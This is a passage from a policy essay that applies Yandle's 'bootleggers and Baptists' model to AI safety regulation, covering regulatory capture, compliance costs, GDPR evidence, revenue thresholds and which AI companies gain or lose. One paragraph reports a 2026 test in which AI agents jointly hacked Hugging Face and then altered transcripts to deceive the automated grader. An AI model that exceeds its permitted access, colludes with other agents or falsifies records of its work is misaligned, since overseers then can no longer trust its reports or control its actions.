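The next part of the essay begins that way, and he asks what observation would prove the believers wrong. Then he declares their position so unscientific and extreme that he will do something he would normally not do and "question their motives as well". He makes three accusations:

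- People who build or fund AI while warning about it are claiming credit for its importance. Andreessen borrows this from the mathematician John von Neumann, who said of the physicist Robert Oppenheimer's remorse over the atomic bomb that some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin.
- Some of the Baptists "are actually Bootleggers", because AI safety experts earn their living as doomers. The cynic has disappeared by this point, and Andreessen makes the charge in his own voice.
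- Worry about AI has become a cult, whose members have worked themselves into a frenzy.

The cult accusation contradicts the other two. People in an apocalyptic frenzy believe that the apocalypse is coming, so the accusation implies that they are sincere. Only the accusation about pay has any connection with Yandle, and it stretches his term to cover salaries.

None of the three bears on whether AI is dangerous, but Andreessen's question about testing does, and it would be just as good a question if safety researchers were unpaid. He gave an answer a few weeks later, when Stratechery's Ben Thompson asked what could change his mind. Andreessen said he would be alarmed if an AI started doing devious things that it had decided to do, such as hiring a hitman and leaving a money trail.

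That would be evidence about machines, which nobody could get by studying researchers' incomes. Some such evidence now exists. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, an article hostile to Amodei's proposals, recounts how OpenAI's agents worked together during a test in July 2026 to hack Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents then altered transcripts of their activities to trick the automated grader. People had set the agents their original task, so Andreessen could fairly say that the incident falls short of his test, but he would then be arguing about the danger rather than about researchers' incomes.

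Jacobs and the technology blog Disconnect both applied the motive test to Andreessen himself. Thompson had noticed a more general problem in the interview, which is that people who understand technology well enough to defend it mostly work for technology companies. Many of those who understand AI well enough to fear it also work on it for a living. Excluding everyone with a financial stake would leave few experts on either side.

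### When a company borrows the sermon

Andreessen's defenders can fairly reply that in Smith and Yandle's covert pattern, bootleggers pretend to share the Baptists' moral motives. Sloboda gives the example of an industry that wants to restrict imports and says it is protecting consumers from shoddy foreign goods. The Cato Institute quotes a passage from the 2014 book that describes health care businesses as "sometimes in the back row of the choir" in the campaign for the Affordable Care Act.

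Yandle found several examples in the politics of the Kyoto climate protocol besides the corn growers. In June 1998 the oil company Shell left the Global Climate Coalition, which opposed the protocol, and the campaign group Friends of the Earth claimed credit. Yandle reports that the chairman of Shell's transport and trading company said Shell was promoting the gas industry in countries with large coal reserves, such as India and China. Gas emits less carbon than coal, so limits on carbon would help Shell sell it. The head of Enron's renewable energy business endorsed President Clinton's plan to fight global warming, which included $3.6 billion in tax credits for renewable energy.

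It is reasonable to be suspicious of a company that sounds like a campaigner. Yandle's cases show who stood to gain, but not that anyone at Shell or Enron disbelieved in global warming. Better evidence of sincerity would include whether the company cared about the issue before there was money in it and whether it backs measures that go against its own interests. The suspicion applies to companies with something to sell, not to a university scientist merely because she gives the same warning as a chief executive.

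### Whether the two groups conspire

Only two of the four patterns, the cooperative and the coordinated, involve contact between the groups, though Sloboda's reading of the noncooperative pattern would add a third. Writers close to Yandle describe the usual relationship in mild terms. Boudreaux and Meiners's volume calls policy making an "often odd and unintentional combination" of reformers and special interests. *Bootleggers, Baptists and Televangelists*, a Mercatus Center study of the tobacco settlement, refers to "tacit collaboration", and Lee says the alliances are often implicit and sometimes explicit. Tacit partners may know that the other side is helping them even though the two never arranged it.

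Critics of Anthropic suspect closer ties between the company and safety advocates. *Against AI Regulatory Capture*, a column on the website Townhall, traces donations from Anthropic investors to AI safety groups. It adds that when a researcher publicly resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, the first three accounts to amplify the news belonged to people who run groups with such funding. If the tracing is right, it is evidence of contact, which puts the case nearer the cooperative pattern, but it is weak evidence of bad faith. A wealthy person who fears AI might well invest in the company he considers most careful and also fund people who campaign for laws. His donations would look much the same as those of an investor who wanted regulation only for profit.

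### Who is fooling whom

People can be useful to a business without misunderstanding what they are doing. Cafe Hayek's *Yandle on Bootleggers and Baptists* (2007), a short notice of a podcast interview with Yandle, says that the selfish use the altruists to provide political cover for politicians. This is fairer than Andreessen's version, in which the "naive ideologues" are dupes.

The tobacco settlement is a good example. Yandle told the Carolina Journal that the cigarette makers got a cartel with a promise of limited competition, which let them double their price and greatly increase their profits, and that the health campaigners celebrated too. People buy fewer cigarettes when the price doubles, so a campaigner who wanted less smoking could know about the makers' profits and still think the bargain worthwhile. Smokers paid for it, and the interviewer noticed that Yandle had left them and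 taxpayers out of his account.

In Smith and Yandle's book, bootleggers fool mainly voters. In Lee's summary of their view, bootleggers exploit voters' moral sympathy as well as their ignorance of the details.

The book suggests that Baptists can be careless. Smith and Yandle recommend exposing the bootleggers and embarrassing the Baptists for supporting them. This advice makes sense only if the Baptists have not faced up to who is profiting and care enough about their cause to feel ashamed. Smith and Yandle also write that the vaguer a campaign's goals are, the more room bootleggers have to shape the details.

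Some AI safety advocates read the details of proposed laws closely. After Anthropic's draft federal bill leaked, Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, defended it in public. He said that any override of state law should be narrow, and promised to make it clearer that states would keep a role in areas such as standards for independent evaluators. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that this was an improvement but still unacceptable, because the bill did not set the very strong federal standard that Anthropic itself had named as a condition for overriding the states. Other advocates may be less careful, but Mowshowitz wanted strict regulation and still objected to particular clauses, which a dupe would be unlikely to do.

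### Whether company support shows that the danger is invented

In September 2026 President Trump answered the chief executives' calls for regulation with a post that Noah quotes. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for rules that would drive them into bankruptcy, and he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX". The question is a fair reason to suspect that the companies expect to survive the rules they ask for, but it does not show that the danger is a hoax. Cigarette makers profited from the tobacco settlement even though smoking does cause cancer.

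R Street concludes that safety laws create openings for capture "regardless of the actual magnitude of these risks". But elsewhere in the article it refers to "technopanics" and says that advocates stoke people's concerns, which somewhat prejudges how large the risks are.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much a company's support can reveal. Imagine 100 proposed safety rules, 30 of which would mainly protect incumbents. Suppose that incumbents back 80% of those 30 and 40% of the other 70, which they might support for the sake of their reputation or to avoid something worse. They would then back 24 protective rules and 28 others. Someone who learns that incumbents support a particular rule should revise the chance that it mainly protects them as follows:

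(0.30 × 0.80) ÷ (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.40) = 0.24 ÷ 0.52 ≈ 46%

The support raises the probability that the accusation is right from 30% to 46%, so it is still slightly more likely to be wrong. The result depends heavily on how often companies back rules that do not protect them. If they back 70% of those rules instead of 40%, the probability rises only to about 33%.

We can learn more by reading the rule. Suppose a clause exempting existing companies appears in 60% of protective rules and 10% of others, whether or not incumbents back them. Finding that clause in a rule that incumbents support would raise the probability that the rule is protective from 46% to about 84%.

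The same method can be applied to the danger. Suppose that someone puts the chance that the danger is real at 20%, and that incumbents have a 52% chance of backing the rule whether it is real or not. Then the calculation is:

(0.20 × 0.52) ÷ (0.20 × 0.52 + 0.80 × 0.52) = 20%

The 52% cancels out, as any other figure would, so the companies' support is not evidence for or against the danger. If companies were a little more likely to back the rule when the danger was real, say 60% against 50%, their support would raise the probability of danger slightly, to 23%. It would lower the probability only if companies were more likely to back the rule when the danger was not real.

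A company with a truly harmful product may fight regulation because admitting the harm invites lawsuits, as cigarette makers did for decades. Anyone who infers from AI companies' support for rules that AI's dangers are a hoax would need to show that these companies would fight the rules if the dangers were real, and Yandle's model does not provide that evidence.

### Judging a rule and judging a motive

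In his tribute to Yandle, McKenzie draws on the economist Philip Wicksteed to argue that it makes no difference to a market whether people produce electric cars to make a profit or to save the planet. Many of a regulation's effects are likewise independent of its supporters' motives. For example, whether a start-up can afford a required audit doesn't depend on how sincerely the audit's supporters fear a catastrophe.

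Under the model, critics can fault a rule without guessing at its supporters' motives. Facebook founder Mark Zuckerberg told Congress in 2018 that a larger company has the resources to comply with more rules and that a smaller one starting out might find it harder. The remark, which Reason quotes in its attack on AI regulation, is good evidence about compliance costs whatever Zuckerberg wanted. The American Conservative allows that Amodei may have "some benevolent intentions" but objects that the outside evaluators he favours have ties to Anthropic. Congress could address that objection by requiring evaluators to be independent, without deciding whether Amodei was sincere.

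Commercial rivals' claims should also be judged separately from their motives. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the frontier labs' proposals "a cartel by any other name". He competes with those labs, so he has a motive too, but whether he is right depends on how the proposals would affect competition.

Motives matter more when a rule leaves decisions to a company's judgement, or when a company makes a promise that nobody can enforce. A chief executive who believes his own warnings is more likely to keep such a promise when it becomes expensive, but advocates cannot use Yandle's model to identify that person in advance. The model can help them predict which clauses a company will support, which is a good reason to read those clauses before welcoming the company's help. It cannot show whether AI is dangerous, so advocates have to study AI itself to find that out.

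## How a safety rule can shelter established companies

A company can gain from a safety rule it must follow if the rule raises its rivals' costs by more. Whether it gains depends mostly on how compliance costs vary with company size and on which companies are exempt.

### The condition for a gain

At first, every company under the rule pays to comply. Some of the incumbent's rivals cannot afford it, so they close, sell themselves or never open. Their customers then have to buy from somebody else, and the companies that remain may be able to raise their prices. The incumbent gains overall if:

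extra profit from facing fewer rivals > its own compliance cost

Suppose, with invented numbers, that complying with a safety rule costs every company $10 million a year, regardless of size. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.05% of it on compliance, while one with $50 million would spend 20%, which few businesses could survive.

Suppose too that 40 companies of the smaller size have combined sales of $2 billion, and that the rule forces half of them to close. Customers with $1 billion to spend now need a new supplier. If the large company wins a quarter of that business and keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar as profit, it earns another $50 million. After paying $10 million for compliance, it is $40 million better off. It would have broken even by taking over the sales of just one small rival.

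This result depends on the cost being fixed. If the rule had instead charged every company 0.5% of revenue, the large company would have paid $100 million and the small one $250,000, and neither would have gained an advantage. Many AI safety duties are close to fixed costs, because a model needs much the same tests whether a thousand people use it or a hundred million. The incumbent also gains nothing from its $10 million if customers switch to a foreign company or a free model that the rule does not cover.

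### What a size threshold changes

Suppose the rule instead exempts every company with revenue below $500 million. (California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, uses this figure to decide which developers have the heaviest duties.) The small companies pay nothing and stay in business, while the large company still pays its $10 million and wins no new customers. The rule now puts the large company at a disadvantage, but 0.05% of its revenue is too little to help a competitor overtake it.

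An exemption can also discourage companies near the threshold from growing. An exempt company with $500 million in revenue and a 20% profit margin makes $100 million. Once it crosses the threshold, it owes the full $10 million and needs $550 million in revenue to make the same profit. A company that doubles its sales every year would reach that level in under two months and might hardly notice the cost. One growing by 5% a year would need about two years, so it would have a reason to hold its sales down or sell itself to a bigger company that already complies. Incumbents may well fear these mid-sized companies most, so an exemption that protects the smallest firms can still give the largest some shelter.

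SB 53 reduces the jump in duties at $500 million in revenue by having two tiers (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, a common measure of training compute, must publish a short report on each new model and report serious incidents, whatever its revenue. Companies above the $500 million threshold have further duties, such as publishing a safety plan. Affiliates' revenue counts toward the threshold, so a rich parent company cannot avoid those duties by working through a small subsidiary.

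A threshold's effect also depends on what it measures. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. A start-up with billions from investors and hardly any sales could easily have trained such a model, but its low revenue would exempt it from the heavier duties of SB 53.

### Seven kinds of rule

The seven main kinds of AI safety rule differ in how many of Yandle's clues they have, such as a prescribed technology or a special review for newcomers.

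| Rule | Who bears most of the burden | Yandle's clues |
|---|---|---|
| Licence before training or release | newcomers, and anyone short of cash while waiting | special review of new products; existing models probably exempt |
| Liability for harm | companies whose products cause harm | none |
| Published safety plans | companies without safety staff | weak: reliance on industry standards |
| Incident reports | companies without staff on call | none |
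| Outside audits | smaller companies, because fees are largely fixed | a prescribed method, if auditors must follow one |
| Duties on cloud providers | companies that rent their computing power | extra checks on those who rent |
| Limits on open-weight release | open developers and those who build on their models | a limit on output |

A licence is the safety rule most like the scrubber law. Yandle gives the example of drug approval, where consumer groups that defend a cautious process also help the companies whose drugs are already approved. Similarly, holders of insecticide permits benefit when environmental groups oppose easier entry for substitutes, some of which are less dangerous. Under an AI licence, a newcomer with nothing on sale would lose more from a six-month wait than a company that could keep selling last year's model. But a drug can sell for years on one approval, whereas AI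 companies replace their best models within months, so established companies would have to keep applying too.

Liability gives established companies the least shelter. Yandle argues that national industries cannot build cartels around the common law, which judges develop case by case, because judges are unpredictable and sometimes shut polluters down. Liability applies to old and new companies alike and does not prescribe safety methods. Small companies may pay more for insurance, but large ones have more to lose in court.

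The size of the penalties can affect whether a safety rule favours established companies. SB 1047 would have allowed penalties of up to 10% of a model's training compute cost for a first offence and 30% for later ones, so the largest companies would have risked the largest sums. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, which is 0.005% of revenue for a company with revenue of $20 billion. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024), Anthropic asked for SB 1047's most significant amendment, under which the state's attorney general could sue only after critical harm had occurred or become imminent. This is one company's request, but it fits Yandle's view that established businesses have little use for liability.

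Unlike a scrubber mandate, SB 53 lets each company write its own safety plan, which it must publish. But the plan must describe how the company incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices", and the largest companies are likely to have the most influence over that consensus. The law also lets a company meet its reporting duty with a system card, a document about a model's tests and risks that many developers already publish. Those developers will spend less on compliance than companies that have to start publishing them.

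Incident reports are a small burden unless the deadline is short. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act requires disclosure within 72 hours (Future of Privacy Forum, *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart*, 2026). A company with lawyers and engineers on call all week will find these deadlines easier to meet than one with a dozen staff.

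Audit requirements could more plausibly shelter established companies, because the fee depends more on the model than on the company's income. However, legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits from SB 53 to meet objections from the bill's opponents, who included technology trade groups. The large companies in those groups would have had a reason to defend the requirement if they had expected audits to protect them.

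Duties on cloud providers mostly affect AI developers that rent computing power. SB 1047 would have made operators of large computing clusters check whether customers meant to train a model that the bill covered, with penalties starting at $50,000. A developer that uses its own chips has no cloud provider to check its plans. Some cloud providers also sell AI models, so they could learn from the check what a competitor was planning.

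Like the spotted owl restrictions, limits on open-weight release reduce supply and help the companies that can still sell, in this case those selling access to closed models. SB 1047's final text required a shutdown switch only for models under the developer's control, which excluded downloaded copies. Brookings still thought a jury might find it careless to release a dangerous model without restrictions, given that people could strip the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A size threshold gives start-ups limited protection, because a start-up far below it has no obligations under the rule but can still lose the free model on which it built its product.

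### What compliance is likely to cost

The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, made the most detailed estimate of compliance costs for large models in its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). It used the strictest version of the EU's AI Act then under negotiation, and compared the total cost of extra internal tests, an outside evaluation, documentation and a quality management system with the investment needed to build a model.

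| Training compute (operations) | Investment per model | Compliance cost | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €61 million | €0.8 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 | €234 million | €1.0 million | 0.42% |
| GPT-4 (about 2 × 10^25) | €457 million | €1.0 million | 0.22% |
| 10^26 | €1,993 million | €1.4 million | 0.07% |

From the smallest model to the largest, investment rises about 33-fold, while compliance cost less than doubles. The burden therefore falls more heavily on smaller developers, which is consistent with the raising-rivals'-costs argument. But a compliance cost of 1.34% of investment is far below the 20% in the invented example, and a company that can raise €61 million for a model is unlikely to abandon it over another €0.8 million.

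The figures probably make the rules look less costly than they are. The Future Society was arguing for stricter rules, and it calls its estimates preliminary. It assumed that the companies already had teams testing for dangerous behaviour, and counted only the costs that the law would add. A newcomer without such a team would have to build one. The investment figures also include chips that a company can reuse for later models, so the added costs are a smaller share of investment than they would be of the cost of a single training run. On the other hand, the estimates use San Francisco salaries and allow for a second outside evaluation after a failed first one.

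Estimates from the United States also suggest that a reporting rule would be a small burden for companies building frontier models. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) examines a federal proposal to make companies with the most advanced models or computing clusters report to the Commerce Department every quarter. The department expected the survey to take 5,000 hours a year in total across at most 15 companies, or 333 hours each if there were 15. Three trade groups called that far too low. Rinehart, who works at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, asked three chatbots to act as a compliance officer, and they estimated 280, 380 and 1,140 hours. Even the highest estimate is about seven months of one person's time, which is very little for a company training models on that scale.

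Rules about how ordinary businesses use AI affect far more companies. Under California's privacy law, up to 52,326 businesses might have to assess the risks of processing personal data and let people opt out of automated decisions. The state's economists put the first-year cost per business at $6,768 for the risk assessment and $21,874 to $32,810 for the opt-out. Rinehart thinks these figures are too low, partly because a small business would have to hire consultants, who might charge $17,760 for the assessment alone. AEI's *The hidden price tag of California’s AI oversight bill* puts the cost of a separate bill, AB 1018, at $2 million to $6 million per firm over ten years.

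None of these numbers deserves much confidence. In 2018, federal auditors reviewed 200 official paperwork estimates and found one that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours. The chatbot's figures are also guesses, and Rinehart himself calls all the estimates "heroic". Still, the gap between the two kinds of law is wide. A reporting rule for frontier labs costs a few rich companies very little, while a rule for everyone who uses automated decisions imposes a fixed cost on thousands of smaller firms.

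### Market concentration after the GDPR

The best evidence on how such a rule affects competition comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which limits how companies collect and share personal data. Enforcement began on 25 May 2018. The GDPR applies to small firms as well as large ones, so it resembles the invented example before the exemption.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, followed more than 27,000 websites through 2018, when the EU began enforcing its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). They visited each site as if from France and recorded which outside suppliers of advertising, audience measurement and other services it contacted. One week after enforcement began, websites' use of these suppliers had fallen by 15%, but the market had become 17% more concentrated. Websites were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers,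 and the increase in concentration came mainly from Google and Facebook. By the end of the year both measures had returned to their earlier levels overall, but concentration in advertising, which had jumped by 25.3%, was still 6.3% higher than before enforcement.

The GDPR led customers to leave small suppliers, which was enough to produce this result even if the suppliers stayed in business. Johnson and colleagues suggest that a business may prefer a large supplier because its product is better or it carries less legal risk. A hospital choosing an AI model might reason the same way, even if a small developer could easily afford the paperwork. Exempting that developer might not help, since a cautious customer might prefer a company that has to meet the rules.

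The study has limits. Websites had been increasing their use of suppliers for years, and the GDPR affected so many sites that the researchers could not find a clean comparison group. They measured market shares rather than prices. Regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, so the return to earlier levels may reflect weak enforcement as much as recovering competition.

Other data support the short-run finding. *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2022) tracked more than 110,000 websites for a year before the GDPR and six months after it. All suppliers lost business, but Google lost relatively less and gained market share in advertising and analytics. Google could have gained that share without lobbying for the law, so evidence that a rule shelters a company doesn't show that the company acted as a bootlegger.

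The effect on new products looks larger. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) used data on 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They attribute the disappearance of about a third of available apps to the GDPR, and found that the entry of new ones fell by half. The missing newcomers included apps people would have used, since the number of new apps that became successful also fell, by more than 40%, according to NBER's summary of the study, *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*. The law did some of what it promised, as apps also became less intrusive.

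Data on website traffic fit the argument less well. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024) covers 6,387 websites and finds that weekly visits fell by about 10% after 18 months, with losses concentrated among the smallest sites. Nearly a quarter of the sites gained visits. An earlier paper, *The Impact of Privacy Laws on Online User Behavior* (2021), divides sites into ten groups by popularity. The least popular group lost up to 21% of its visits and the most popular lost 9%, but the four groups just below the most popular lost between 6% and 7%.

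*Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a systematic review, concludes that small and medium-sized firms are increasingly at a disadvantage. That conclusion does not transfer directly to laws for frontier AI, which exempt nearly all such firms. The GDPR is more comparable to rules like California's on automated decisions.

### Rules that fall only on companies downstream

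A rule can also shelter a large AI company by not applying to it. Many businesses adapt a large developer's general model for a purpose such as medical screening. Opponents of rules for model developers often argue that legislators should regulate these uses instead. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) presents a mathematical model of what might follow from that approach.

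In the simplest version a developer makes a model with safety level β₀, and a specialist then raises it to β₁. Each pays for its own contribution, and the cost grows with the square of the improvement. Customers pay more for safer products, so revenue is proportional to β₁, and the two companies share it. The developer keeps a share δ. With r for revenue per unit of safety and c₀ and c₁ for the two companies' costs, their profits are:

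developer: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

specialist: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

In this example, r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1, and the developer and the specialist split the revenue equally. With no regulation, the developer raises safety to 0.25 and the specialist adds another 0.25, for a total of 0.5. Each makes a profit of 0.1875.

Suppose a rule requires only the specialist to reach a safety level of 0.49. The developer can then spend nothing on safety, knowing that the specialist must make up the difference to sell anything. Safety falls to 0.49, below its level before the rule. The developer's profit rises to 0.245, and the specialist's drops to about 0.005, barely enough to keep it in business.

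Laufer and colleagues prove that, in this simple version, whenever both companies get a share of the revenue, some weak standard for the specialist alone will lower safety. The range of standards that backfire widens as the developer's share grows. A standard at or above the level the companies would have reached anyway cannot backfire.

A rule that binds both companies can have the opposite effect. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises to 0.25. Both would have liked to invest more from the start, but neither could trust the other to do its part, and the rule commits them both. Companies might therefore welcome regulation without wanting to harm a rival.

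The model assumes one developer, no new entrants, a regulator everyone obeys and customers who pay for safety. If customers do not pay for safety, the developer has little reason to invest in it, and a weak rule has less to undermine. The result is a warning about where to place a rule, not an estimate of how often real laws backfire. It also gives critics of the frontier labs a reason to look closely at laws that regulate only how AI is used, since a large developer could gain from such a law even if the law does not mention developers.

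### Whether thresholds stay where they are

An exemption protects small companies only while they fall below its threshold. Legislators might lower the threshold once the established companies have adapted to the rule, or technology might make the threshold obsolete.

So far the dollar thresholds in American state laws have risen. Amendments to California's SB 53 raised its revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, as first passed, covered developers that spent at least $100 million on compute, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025). Later amendments brought it closer to California's law, and by August 2026 California, New York and Illinois all used the $500 million revenue threshold, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026). Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* estimates that SB 53 covers five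 to eight companies. That count is rough, because the same article claims that no current model reaches the law's compute threshold, in which case the law would cover nobody.

A threshold set at a fixed number of computing operations also covers poorer companies each year as computing gets cheaper. If the price halved every two years, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost $25 million in four years. SB 1047 began with only a compute test, and its drafters added the $100 million cost test for this reason.

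The EU is more exposed to this drift. Its AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of reaching that level at tens of millions of euros. The Commission can update the threshold, but until it does, any developer that crosses it has the extra duties, whatever its income. Developers below the threshold have some duties too. The safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice covers only models with systemic risk, but the chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers of general-purpose models (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*).

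There are also safety arguments for a lower compute threshold. The Future Society wanted strict duties to start at 10^24 operations, a tenth of the level the EU chose. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the ones it covered. Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California’s AI Safety Law* reports that the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, made a similar complaint about thresholds based on compute costs and added that they could also cover harmless systems. The California committee expects that developers may need less compute to build a dangerous model as training becomes more efficient.

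If that happens, safety advocates will have good reason to ask for a lower threshold, and incumbents may have a commercial reason to agree. California would need a new law to make the change. An early version of SB 53 let the attorney general adjust which developers it covered, but legislators replaced that power with yearly recommendations from the state's Department of Technology, starting in 2027. In the EU, the Commission could lower the threshold without a new law.

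## Which companies gain and which lose

AI companies sell different things, so the same safety rule can raise one company's profits and cut another's. If a law stopped developers from publishing the weights of powerful models, companies that sell access to closed models would face less competition from free ones, while chipmakers would lose customers who buy processors to run models themselves. Critics who claim that "big AI" wants regulation should therefore specify which businesses they mean, since how a company makes its money is usually a better guide to its interests than its size.

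### Frontier labs

OpenAI and Anthropic mainly sell access to closed models, so they would gain from a rule that removed cheaper substitutes. Chinese open-weight models are the most obvious target. Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, accused the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI in July 2026 of "distilling" Anthropic's technology by training its Kimi model on the answers of Anthropic's models. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions against Chinese firms that do this on an industrial scale. If the accusation is true, Anthropic has a legitimate grievance, but sanctions that kept Kimi out of the American market would also let Anthropic charge more.

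A government can use the same powers against a closed lab. The export controls that the Commerce Department imposed on Anthropic's newest models in June 2026 applied only to foreign nationals. GlobalCapital's *Europe must bolster capital markets in response to US AI interventions* reports that Anthropic still cut off all public access to its Fable model, including in the United States, and said it had to do so "to ensure compliance". Ramzanali and Lenhart write that the White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit the release of its next model.

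Such an order could cost the invented company with $20 billion in revenue nearly all of the $40 million it gained from the rule after paying for compliance. Suppose the government suspends a model that brings in a quarter of the company's revenue, and no customers switch to its older models. In two weeks the company would lose about $190 million in sales and, at 20 cents of profit per dollar, $38 million in profit.

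Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) lists what the two labs lobbied on from July to September 2026. Anthropic's topics included export controls, children's online safety and a bill that would make data centre companies pay electricity costs that now fall on households. OpenAI's included cybersecurity evaluations for its most advanced models, safety oversight, and antitrust protection for competitors that share information. The antitrust protection comes closest to the cartel that Andreessen and Yandle warned about, but its effect on competition would depend on the wording. Competitors can warn each other about a security flaw without limiting what anyone can sell, whereas an agreement to delay new models would limit output, even if it also made AI safer.

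Meta and Google earn most of their revenue from advertising. A rule that kept AI model prices up would matter less to them, and limits on open-weight releases could hurt Meta. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly told President Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. But the head of Google DeepMind proposed a self-regulatory body for the industry, so dependence on advertising does not determine a company's position.

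Market position may explain Zuckerberg's view better. In 2018, when Facebook dominated social networking, he told Congress that he was ready to work on "real reform", according to Reason. In AI, his company has been trying to catch up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so it would have less to protect. Politics could also explain the change, since Congress was threatening to regulate him in 2018, while the president he called in 2026 disliked regulation.

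### Cloud providers

Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent computing power to other companies that build and run AI. Microsoft has also invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, so a rule that raised a lab's profits could benefit a cloud provider whose own models are less successful. The provider could also earn more from renting computing power to the lab, since labs spend much of their money on computing.

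Cloud providers also rent computing power to small developers and host open-weight models. They would lose customers if a licence requirement kept small developers out of the market, and a cap on training compute would directly reduce rentals. It is therefore unclear whether strict rules for model developers would benefit them overall.

The effect of identity checks on customers is easier to assess. A large provider already verifies corporate customers and has lawyers to handle foreign ones, while a small company that rents out a few thousand processors might have to set up a new system. Large providers also sell computing to governments, which would help them if a law required secure facilities for testing models. These are reasons to expect large providers to gain, but nobody appears to have measured the advantage. Strict checks could, however, drive foreign customers to providers outside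 American jurisdiction.

The GAIN AI Act, a 2025 proposal, would have required American chipmakers to offer advanced AI chips to domestic buyers before selling them abroad. Webull's *Nvidia CEO Huang Blasts Proposed State AI Laws Moments After Trump Meeting* reports that major cloud providers backed it, which is the best evidence of what these companies want. They buy enormous numbers of these chips, so they would have benefited considerably from priority access. Their support fits the bootlegger role closely, although the rule would have burdened their supplier and foreign competitors more than small American competitors.

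### Chipmakers

Nvidia designs most of the processors that companies use to train AI, and it profits when customers train more models. It can lose from almost any rule that limits computing, including the export controls that the United States has tightened since 2022 to keep advanced chips out of China. The government justifies these controls mainly on national security grounds, but many AI safety advocates support them to slow the spread of computing power.

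Nvidia has lost a large market in China, partly because of American export controls. When the first licence rules arrived in 2022, the company warned that they could affect about $400 million of Chinese sales in one quarter, nearly 7% of the $5.9 billion in revenue it expected, according to S&P Global. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, later complained that the company had gone "from 95% market share to 0%" in China's AI chip market. Beijing also contributed to the loss by banning foreign AI chips.

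Nvidia has openly fought the chip export controls. Goldman (2025) reports in *Nvidia lashes out at Biden's last-minute export controls on AI chips* that the company attacked the Biden administration's final chip rule and was quick to praise Trump. Gizmodo quotes Nvidia dismissing the thinking behind such controls as "doomer science fiction". In Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia's Huang Urges Tech Leaders to Avoid AI Fearmongering* (2026), Huang says more mildly that "warning is good, scaring is less good", in reply to a question about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

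Huang also defends open-weight models, including in his first post on X, in July 2026 (Lichtenberg 2026, *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*). Nvidia has a commercial reason to support them. Everyone who runs an open model needs processors, and selling to thousands of smaller customers makes Nvidia less dependent on a few giant ones, some of which design their own chips.

Nvidia, which Infobae values at about $6 trillion, opposes some AI controls. Its opposition disproves the general claim that big AI companies want safety rules, but it is consistent with Yandle's model, which predicts support only from companies that expect to profit. TechRadar's *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang steers Trump, Congress against AI chip limits* reports that Huang said he supported export controls in general while arguing against the GAIN AI Act.

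The GAIN AI Act had both kinds of supporter that Yandle considers necessary. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favours AI safeguards, argued that every advanced chip sold abroad was one that American researchers could not use. The cloud providers supported the act for commercial reasons. Huang met Trump to argue against it, and lawmakers soon dropped it from the annual defence bill. The timing does not prove that the meeting caused this, but the case shows that a proposal can have both kinds of support and still fail when a powerful company stands to lose.

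### Open-weight developers and start-ups

People who accuse AI companies of regulatory capture usually name open-weight developers and start-ups as the victims. A developer that gives its model away cannot easily pass on the cost of compliance, and may be unable to obey a rule that requires control over copies on other people's computers. Start-ups that build on free models can lose too.

The EU's AI Act shows that small and open developers can also win favourable terms. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) describes wide exemptions for free and open-source AI, although providers of open general-purpose models must still respect copyright and publish a summary of their training data. French president Emmanuel Macron lobbied openly for exemptions that would help Mistral, a French start-up. His support is a counterexample to R Street's argument that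 small firms lack political contacts. The German non-profit LAION also campaigned for open-source AI.

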